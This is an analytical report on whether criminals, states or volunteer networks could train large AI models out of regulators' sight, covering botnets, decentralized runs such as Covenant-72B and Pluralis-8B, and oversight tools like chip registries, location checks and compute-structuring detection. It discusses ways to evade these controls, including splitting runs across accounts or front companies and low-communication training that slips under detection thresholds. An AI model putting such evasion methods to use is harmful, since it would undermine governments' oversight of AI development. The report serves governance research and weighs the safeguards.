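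More recent attacks have reached servers. The Hacker News reported in October 2026 that a program called PoeLLM had infected more than 3,400 servers to mine cryptocurrency. The number of GPUs in them is unclear, but if only one server in 100 had eight H100s, the attackers would control 272 H100s, more than the equivalent of 100,000 gaming computers. Daily Security Review's *Attackers Exploit Open Source AI Framework Ray to Build Self-Replicating Botnet* describes attacks on clusters that run Ray, a program for distributing AI work over many machines. The attackers used these clusters to mine cryptocurrency, steal data and send attack traffic.

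The main difficulty is keeping access to the hijacked computers for long enough. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP on rented H100s costs about $210,000 a day, and a customer billed for it would complain long before the run ended. A company that owned the chips would notice its own jobs slowing down. Thieves could split the run among several accounts, but each additional victim might report them.

Stolen accounts are better suited to adapting an existing open-weight model. One server with eight H100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion word fragments in a day and a half, and a large company might overlook the $800 bill.

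### Has anyone tried it?

Academic researchers proposed a botnet for distributed AI computing in 2022 (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, *AIBot*). The first known criminal offer appeared in 2026, when the security company Flare found an underground advertisement for software called Mycelium. The seller promised to sort infected machines by their processors, GPUs and any AI models or accounts on them, then assign work to each (Morag, 2026, *Mycelium Framework*).

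The advertisement offered to run finished models, for example to write fraudulent messages, but not to train new ones. Running a small model on a botnet is much easier than training one because each computer can answer requests independently. The seller provided no source code or other proof that the software worked, and Flare found no other trace of it in underground sources.

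## How far could volunteer networks get?

A volunteer training network has the consent of the machines' owners, so unlike criminals who hijack computers, it doesn't have to hide. It can run for months and use much better chips. Even so, Covenant-72B, the largest well-documented volunteer run, used only about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly half the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues and a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

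### Models trained over the internet

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 with the long-term goal of letting anyone contribute computing power to open AI systems, according to The Decoder. But only approved participants could join that run, and they supplied at most 112 H100s at a time. Another startup, Nous Research, then built a network called Psyche and used it to train Consilience 40B, also with approved participants. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes that run as a test of whether training works at internet speeds. The model scored 24 percent on MMLU, where guessing gets 25 percent.

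Covenant AI opened its training run to anyone with suitable hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the process. In each round, participants trained separately for 20 minutes and uploaded compressed updates to the model. A program called a validator tested some of the updates on small batches of text to see whether they reduced the model's errors, then chose up to 20 to merge. Everyone downloaded the chosen updates, and the exchange took about 70 seconds. The validator also penalized updates that helped less on the sender's assigned text than on other text, a sign that the sender had copied someone else's work. Contributors earned tokens through Bittensor, a blockchain network for AI projects.

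Each Covenant participant had to hold the whole model. Pluralis, another startup, gives each machine only a few of the model's layers, which lets much smaller machines take part. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B this way over 40 days in May and June 2026. For the same peak computing power, the network processed 63 percent as much text as an ordinary H100 cluster.

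The table lists five completed runs. The compute figures for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are published, and the others come from applying the 6ND formula to each model's size and amount of training text. The last column gives the cost of the same compute on H100s rented in one place at October 2026 prices.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Hardware | Equivalent rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
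| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s | $110,000 |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants' GPUs | $550,000 |
| Node0-7.5B, 2025 | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | $3,000 |
| Covenant-72B, 2025–26 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s | $910,000 |
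| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | About 60 contributors' machines and 44 of Pluralis's own | $59,000 |

The GPU count for Node0, the forerunner of Pluralis-8B, comes from Pluralis.

Lack of money doesn't explain why these runs were so small. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that startups in this field had raised about $145 million, including $50 million for Nous Research and $20 million for Prime Intellect. That total would rent the chips for seven runs at the EU's threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that Pluralis had raised $7.6 million from investors including CoinFund and Union Square Ventures. These companies were mainly trying to show that their method works, and Prime Intellect later trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting.

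### Hobbyists and paid suppliers

Covenant-72B's contributors were volunteers only in the sense that nobody had to approve them. Macrocosmos, which has a competing project, estimates in its post *Orion-100B* that eight B200 datacenter chips cost about $50 an hour, or $108,000 for 90 days, and concludes that almost no one can join such a run. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but an average of only 17 contributed in each round.

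Nous Research's more recent work also relies on professional hardware. In *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company says it adapted an existing 36-billion-parameter model on Psyche, using machines "spread out through data centers".

Pluralis-8B came closer to a hobbyist project. Pluralis excluded most datacenter chips, and 55 percent of the 330 machines that contributed over the run used one of two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. But a machine needed at least 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory to join, more than most gaming computers have, and the median machine had 504 gigabytes. That suggests many of the cards were in servers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says that its runs combine GPUs in people's homes with cloud machines and GPUs rented out by small operators.

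Pluralis also did much of the work itself. The model had seven stages, and only Pluralis machines ran the first and last. Those two stages accounted for about 30 percent of the pooled computing power. Pluralis kept four more machines in each of the five middle stages. The whole pool had about the same peak speed as 40 H100s.

Pluralis admitted 208 of the 612 applicants that Avraham and colleagues counted by internet address. It limited the run to 60 contributors at a time, and most rejected requests arrived when the run was full. A larger network could therefore have found more members, but 612 applicants is far from mass participation.

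### How fast the runs are growing

In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the largest internet-scale runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The leading companies' training compute was growing about 5-fold a year but was still 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, volunteer networks would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers this unlikely this decade because the networks would struggle to collect enough chips.

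According to the paper, slow connections probably won't be the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 saved bandwidth in only two ways, by merging the copies of the model every 100 steps and by sending 8-bit numbers. If it had sent 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of the values, the same connections could have supported a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs more text, so the run could use 64 times as much compute. Sending data while the chips keep working might allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together these changes would bring INTELLECT-1's method to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, although nobody has tested the full combination at that size.

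Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026, did not narrow the gap, since training Grok 4 still took about 1,000 times as much compute. Covenant-72B performs about as well on several tests as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that the model would have been good to use in 2023 or 2024 but is somewhat old-fashioned now (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

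The speed gap may be larger than the December analysis implied. Epoch AI gave the Covenant network's effective speed as 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 1/300 of a leading datacenter's. At that speed, the run would have taken six days. But the project, under its earlier name, Templar, reports that the run began on 12 September 2025, and it was still going at the end of December. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10^16 operations per second, less than 1/4,000 of the datacenter's speed.

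At 20-fold growth a year, a volunteer network would reach the EU's threshold around March 2027. The runs since Covenant-72B don't suggest this will happen. Pluralis-8B used a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's compute, and Pluralis-13B, a systems test in September 2026, used about a hundredth. Macrocosmos says distributed training has now reached models with 100 billion parameters, but such a model would need to train on about 800 billion word fragments to match Covenant-72B's compute. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a trillion-parameter model. That run would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 250 times as much as Covenant-72B, assuming 20 word fragments per parameter and all parameters in use at every step.

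A 90-day run at the EU's threshold would need about 320 participants like Covenant's working at once, 16 times the maximum Covenant allowed. The run would cost about $35 million at Macrocosmos's price, compared with $19 million for H100s in one place, and the extra copies of the model would reduce efficiency further. It would need about 14,000 machines if they were like those in Pluralis-8B.

Someone would have to pay for a larger network. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that token prices and the cost of B200 chips left Covenant's contributors little room to improve their work. A network can attract more chips by paying contributors more, but at market prices it has no cost advantage over a company that rents the same chips in one building.

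### What Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest

The best-known example of mass participation is Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. Interest surged in early 2020 because the project was studying the virus that causes COVID-19. Kryś and colleagues put the network's peak at 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors. Epoch AI gives the peak speed as 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. If all of it went into training, that would be enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is close to the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

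A real training run would waste much of this speed. Pluralis-8B's chips averaged 24 percent of their peak speed, and at that rate a network as fast as Folding@home would reach only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Gaming cards have become faster, though, and a network of 280,000 RTX 3070s running day and night at 24 percent of their peak could reach 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But that card has only a third of the memory that Pluralis required, and the 2020 surge in volunteers was temporary. A volunteer run above the EU's threshold is conceivable, but it would need as much public enthusiasm as the pandemic produced, sustained for months.

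Folding@home's task was also much easier to divide than training a model. Scientists can learn how a protein moves from many separate simulations, so each volunteer's computer can work alone for hours and send back a result. If one computer drops out, the project can give its task to another. In training, participants have to keep exchanging results, and a bad contribution can affect everyone's copy of the model.

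One part of AI training does resemble Folding@home. In reinforcement learning, separate machines can generate answers to practice questions, and a smaller group of machines then uses those answers to update the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters and collecting answers from more than 800 machines. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether the distributed method caused this.

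Bitcoin suggests a higher limit than Folding@home. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI datacenter capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) argues that unpaid volunteers can't match the big companies' compute but paid contributors could far exceed it. It estimates that Bitcoin miners used 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times what 350,000 H100s would draw.

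Long works at Pluralis, which would profit from such a network. His comparison with Bitcoin mining shows only that people will build a lot of hardware if the pay is good enough. Bitcoin mining machines can't train language models, so a paid AI network would have to compete for AI chips with the big companies, which already own most of them.

From these two examples, Epoch AI concludes that volunteer runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold, enough to sustain the current growth rate for three to six years. These figures are inconsistent. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase would take about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. If the estimate of available hardware is right, growth will have to slow sooner than Epoch AI suggests.

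### Who is responsible, and who could stop a run?

Volunteer networks have little reason to hide, and hiding would be difficult because they recruit strangers. During the Pluralis-8B run, a public dashboard showed how many machines were taking part and where they were. Covenant AI published its model under a license that lets anyone use it, and the blockchain records who took part. A regulator could easily find such a run, or even join it. It would be harder to determine who counts as the developer, who has to report the run and who could shut it down. AI laws mostly assume that a single organization can be held responsible for a model.

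For the runs so far, it would be reasonable to treat Covenant AI and Pluralis as the developers and expect them to report, even though other people owned most of the chips. Covenant AI chose its model's design and training text, and it changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, when progress slowed. It later did further training on its own to turn the model into a chatbot. Pluralis played a similar role in its run. The chip owners knew much less. A Pluralis contributor held only a few layers of the model and could not have calculated the run's total compute from those alone.

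Long warns that no one party could halt a collectively trained model, and calls this the "No-Off Problem". Kryś and colleagues share the concern. Long still thinks such networks would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because they would be more transparent than a private company and give more people a say.

Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, presents the lack of an off switch as an advantage. He writes in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that governments can seize a datacenter but not a network of millions of devices. CoinFund has invested in Pluralis, which he says trained its 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs. But Avraham and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, report 330 contributors' machines in total and about 60 at a time.

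Pluralis could have stopped that run within minutes by switching off its own machines, because they ran the model's first and last stages and no text could pass through the model without them. It could also exclude individual contributors, because each machine needed a credential from a Pluralis server to connect to the others, and the credential expired unless the server renewed it. Only Pluralis machines merged the updates. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralized.

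They also say that no single party ever holds the complete model. That was true of the contributors, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of their work in cloud storage, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model.

Covenant-72B had more than one point of control. All participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, training would have stopped until the participants found another service. Participants also depended on Bittensor for pay. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects and shutting down some of their infrastructure without agreement. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization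 theatre'* (2026). The accusations come from one side of a business dispute, and Steeves did not directly address them. If they are true, one person could cut off the money for a training run.

The same dispute shows that removing a developer may not be enough. Steeves predicted that Bittensor projects would learn to run without a leader, and the trillion-parameter plan comes from the part of Bittensor that remained after Covenant AI left. BlockEden.xyz, which describes the plan, sells blockchain services. To end a run permanently, a government might therefore have to act against whoever pays the contributors as well as whoever designed the model.

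Even if training is stopped, nobody can recall the downloaded copies of a finished model such as Covenant-72B. But Kryś and colleagues point out that running them for many users usually takes a large datacenter, where governments can intervene. A volunteer network that also ran the finished model would weaken that control.

Contributors to Long's proposed networks would own shares in a model that nobody could copy out of the network, so the model would work only while enough of them kept their machines running. A government would have no single copy to seize, but it could still target the market for the shares. Contributors who couldn't sell their shares would have less reason to keep paying for electricity.

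A network would have no off switch only if it could admit members, merge updates, pay contributors and repair its software without relying on any one organization. Pluralis says it aims to build a system without central coordination. In its September 2026 test, the machines passed work directly to one another instead of through central programs.

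## Which safeguards work against which actors?

Volunteer networks recruit in public, so governments need most of their safeguards for actors that hide. The strongest safeguards against companies and criminal groups rely on police, courts and employees who are free to talk. A state controls all three at home, so other governments have to rely more on tracking its chips. Rahman rates three of six possible countermeasures as less effective against states than against other actors, and the other three as equally effective against both. Few of the safeguards he recommends were fully in place in late 2026.

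### RAND's capability tiers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts hacking operations into five capability tiers, called operational capacity categories. Each tier's budget is the most an attacker would spend on one operation, not the attacker's total wealth.

| Tier | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers | One person for days | $1,000 | None |
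| 2 | Professional hackers trying easy targets | One person for weeks | $10,000 | Their own tools |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, rich terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals for months | $1 million | Large hacking infrastructure or inside access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on ordinary operations | 100 people for a year | $10 million | State resources and legal cover |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 experts for years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

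RAND designed the tiers to help AI companies protect their models from theft. Stealing a model takes different resources from training one, because a thief only has to copy a file once. The next table therefore adds the chips, staff and legal protection that a secret training run needs. Its placement of individual countries is approximate.

| Actor | Closest tier | Chips | Staff able to train large models | Legal protection |
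|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China | 5 | Millions | Yes | Full at home |
| Russia | 4 or 5 | Possibly about 10,000 | Yes | Full at home |
| Iran, North Korea | 4 | No large cluster known | None known | Full at home |
| Large AI company | None | Hundreds of thousands or more | Yes | Little |
| Cartel, ransomware gang, large militant group | 3 | No large cluster known | None known | Little, except in areas they control |
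| Small extremist cell | 1 or 2 | None | None | None |
| Volunteer network | None | Hundreds | Yes, among the organizers | Little |

A high RAND tier doesn't mean that an actor could train a model in secret. North Korea has excellent hackers but no known cluster. RAND caps the budget of a tier 4 operation at $10 million, about half the cost of renting compute for a training run at the EU's threshold. Large AI companies have no tier because RAND treats them as targets. A state with good hackers and few chips might do better to steal a model. A later RAND report applies the same tiers to the theft of training methods, which are harder to protect than a model because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

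### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry records each chip's owner, transfers and eventual disposal. Officials can then look for missing chips without first finding the building that holds them.

Location checks would show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

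Rahman's claim that location checks on enough chips would make distributed training impossible seems too strong. A check accurate to within 300 kilometers could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is in China, but not whether 5,000 chips are in one building or spread over 20 buildings in the same region. The checks would still help, because officials would notice if thousands of chips stopped replying.

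Another proposal is to build chips that exchange data quickly only within an approved group. Rahman thinks this would block distributed training. But a version Ansari describes would still allow one gigabyte per second outside the group, which is 80 times the speed of the internet connections in Rahman's main scenarios.

No international registry exists. In April 2026, Ansari rated both registries and software-based location checks "near-term", meaning they still needed engineering work. A developer could also combine new, registered chips with older ones that lack the necessary firmware, so officials might see only part of a run.

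A registry would work well against companies, whose purchases leave records, and against groups that have no smuggling network. It would be less reliable against a state that makes its own chips or controls the records. Ansari expects that state laboratories could tamper with individual chips but not with thousands one by one. A flaw that a state inserts during design or manufacture is the greater danger, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

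### Customer checks by cloud providers

The cloud provider is the obvious place to check actors that rent chips. It can verify who a customer is, who owns it and why it wants the chips. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold. A warning at half the EU's threshold would come at about 3.5 million chip-hours. The provider would not need to see the customer's code or data.

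Customer identity checks are only partly in place, because the American remote-access rule requires them only for certain datacenters abroad. They can stop a sanctioned government or militant group that rents under its own name, but a good front company might pass them. They reveal little about a large AI company that the provider already knows, and they don't cover anyone who trains on their own chips.

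### Detecting compute structuring

A customer with a valid identity could still use compute structuring. Ansari's example is BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its developers could in theory have split the work into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a two-step method for finding such jobs:

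1. Software compares each job with limits on total operations, speed and the data rate between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. If the legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP, they suggest a limit of 10^24 for this step, so that the software also picks up parts of a larger run.
2. The software adds up the customer's suspicious jobs. It combines those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within a few years, someone investigates.

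The main argument is that a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires. This argument is based on reasoning through possible cases, not on tests with real cloud data.

The method also depends on optimistic assumptions. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a leading training run and that these companies will share their records. But a run at the EU's threshold needs only about 3,200 chips for 90 days, which much smaller companies could supply. The software adds up each customer's jobs, so five front companies would look like five separate customers unless the identity checks connected them.

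Low-communication training is harder to detect. Seferis and Fist say their method fails if the sites exchange almost no data, but they expect it to detect a run that sends 1,000 times less data than usual. In Rahman's scenario for 10^25 FLOP, the sites merge their models every 19 steps and compress each message 150-fold, so they send about 2,850 times less data than usual. A provider could lower its detection threshold to catch such a run, but it would then have to investigate more innocent customers.

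Providers also need to recognize training. Ansari reports that software has done this with 95 percent accuracy, but on jobs that nobody was trying to disguise. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, warn that the defense against structuring fails if customers can make training look like other work. They developed a classifier and tested it on disguised training. They argue that training's energy needs limit what a customer can hide, and that the same limit applies to a datacenter owner who hides training from a regulator. If they are right, their method could also help inspectors check a large company's declared chips.

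Cloud providers already collect most of the necessary data for billing and maintenance, but they have no common system for combining it. Such a system would mainly affect companies and groups that rent chips, and would not reveal a training run that a state conducts on its own hardware.

### Whistleblower rewards

Whistleblowers can report any kind of project, including one on privately owned chips. Rahman proposes a reward program for reports of unauthorized training runs, modeled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by May 2026, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. MIRI considers whistleblower protections easy to introduce because they need no new technology.

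More sites also mean more possible informers. Under the 16-chip limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, Rahman's cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP uses 34 sites, while a run of 10^26 uses about 4,700. Suppose two people know about each site, and each person has a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting the project, the same invented figure as in earlier examples. Over two years, the chance that someone reports it is about 13 percent for the smaller run and practically 100 percent for the larger one.

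The size of the reward matters too. Thirty percent of California's maximum fine of $1 million is $300,000, which may be too little for a well-paid engineer to risk a career. Thirty percent of a €600 million European fine would be €180 million. When there is no fine to share, as with a militant group, a government can pay from its own budget. The United States already offers up to $10 million for information about Hezbollah's finances.

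Rewards for informers deter companies more than states. A company's former employees can talk to investigators freely. Criminal groups can threaten informers, but the police can protect those who come forward. A state can stop its staff from leaving the country and punish their families, and a foreign reward program may have no safe way to reach the staff.

### Limits on memory as well as speed

The treaty draft originally limited unregistered clusters by computing speed alone. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site using them could stay within the limit with over three times the memory of 16 H100s, and hold a larger model. MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory in datacenter chips), the amount in 16 H100s.

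According to Rahman, the new limit reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. He estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 percent more, while MIRI had estimated a month earlier that the cost would nearly double. The number of sites would still rise fivefold.

No law sets such a limit. It would hurt a gang more than a state or large company, because an increase from $31 million to about $46 million is small for anyone who can already afford thousands of chips. For richer actors, the larger number of sites matters more, because it gives inspectors and informers more chances to find the project. The gaming cards that most contributors to Pluralis-8B used would not count toward the limit, because they have a different kind of memory.

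### Challenge inspections

Inspectors can confirm what a building contains, but only if they know where to look. If a project had 34 sites among 10,000 possible buildings, the treaty draft's 20 visits a year, made at random, would have a 7 percent chance of finding one. If chip records and informers narrowed the list to 100 buildings, five of which belonged to the project, the chance would rise to 68 percent.

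Rahman recommends visiting several suspected sites at the same time, because training with newer methods can continue after some sites are lost. Ansari rates physical inspection as technically ready, but no AI treaty gives inspectors the right to enter. Police can already search property belonging to a company or criminal group in their own country if they have enough evidence for a warrant. A foreign state can refuse or delay a visit, as Iran has done with nuclear inspectors.

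### Falling compute needs

These safeguards become less effective as training takes less compute. In "The Closing Window", Barnett argues that governments would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, which is harder and more intrusive. At some point, small groups could train models that only large companies can train today.

The table uses RAND's budgets to estimate how soon this might happen. It gives the time until each tier could afford to rent the chips for a model that costs $19 million to train today, at the three rates of algorithmic progress used earlier.

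| Tier and budget | 3-fold yearly fall in compute | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4, $10 million | 7 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Tier 3, $1 million | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 9 months |
| Tier 2, $10,000 | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |

Like the earlier cost estimates, these assume stable rents and access to new methods. The resulting model would probably be worse than the open-weight models available by then. But if the compute needed fell 10-fold each year, 16 chips could do the work of 3,200 after 2.3 years. A developer could then train at one unregistered site and would no longer need distributed training.

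Barnett points out that nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late to regain control, so he recommends acting early. He says governments should track existing chips and keep chip production concentrated in a few places. They could also limit direct chip sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead. He expects the costs of these measures to be relatively small today.

### Objections to monitoring small clusters

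Critics object to the effect on privacy, because records of what chips compute can reveal a company's trade secrets or a university's unpublished research. Baker and colleagues limit their verification scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. Ansari adds that governments could misuse a chip registry, and that large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors.

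Monitoring small clusters could also be expensive. If 1 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data were in groups of 16, inspectors would have to watch more than 12,000 sites. Rahman expects the memory limit to cause little trouble because an ordinary eight-chip server falls below it. That is true of H100 servers, but a server with eight of the newer B200 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s and would need registration under the draft.

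The sovereignty objection applies mostly to chips that a foreign authority could slow down or switch off. Such controls would give the few countries that produce advanced chips power over everyone else's computing. The IAEA, by comparison, can't shut down a reactor remotely. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to approve each shutdown, but Ansari says nobody has worked out the details.

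These objections are much weaker against a registry of chip sales than against monitoring what small clusters compute. A registry would mainly burden manufacturers and dealers, and would not need to record what the chips are used for. Barnett's case for tracking chips early is therefore stronger than the case for repeatedly lowering the size limit, since each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under surveillance.
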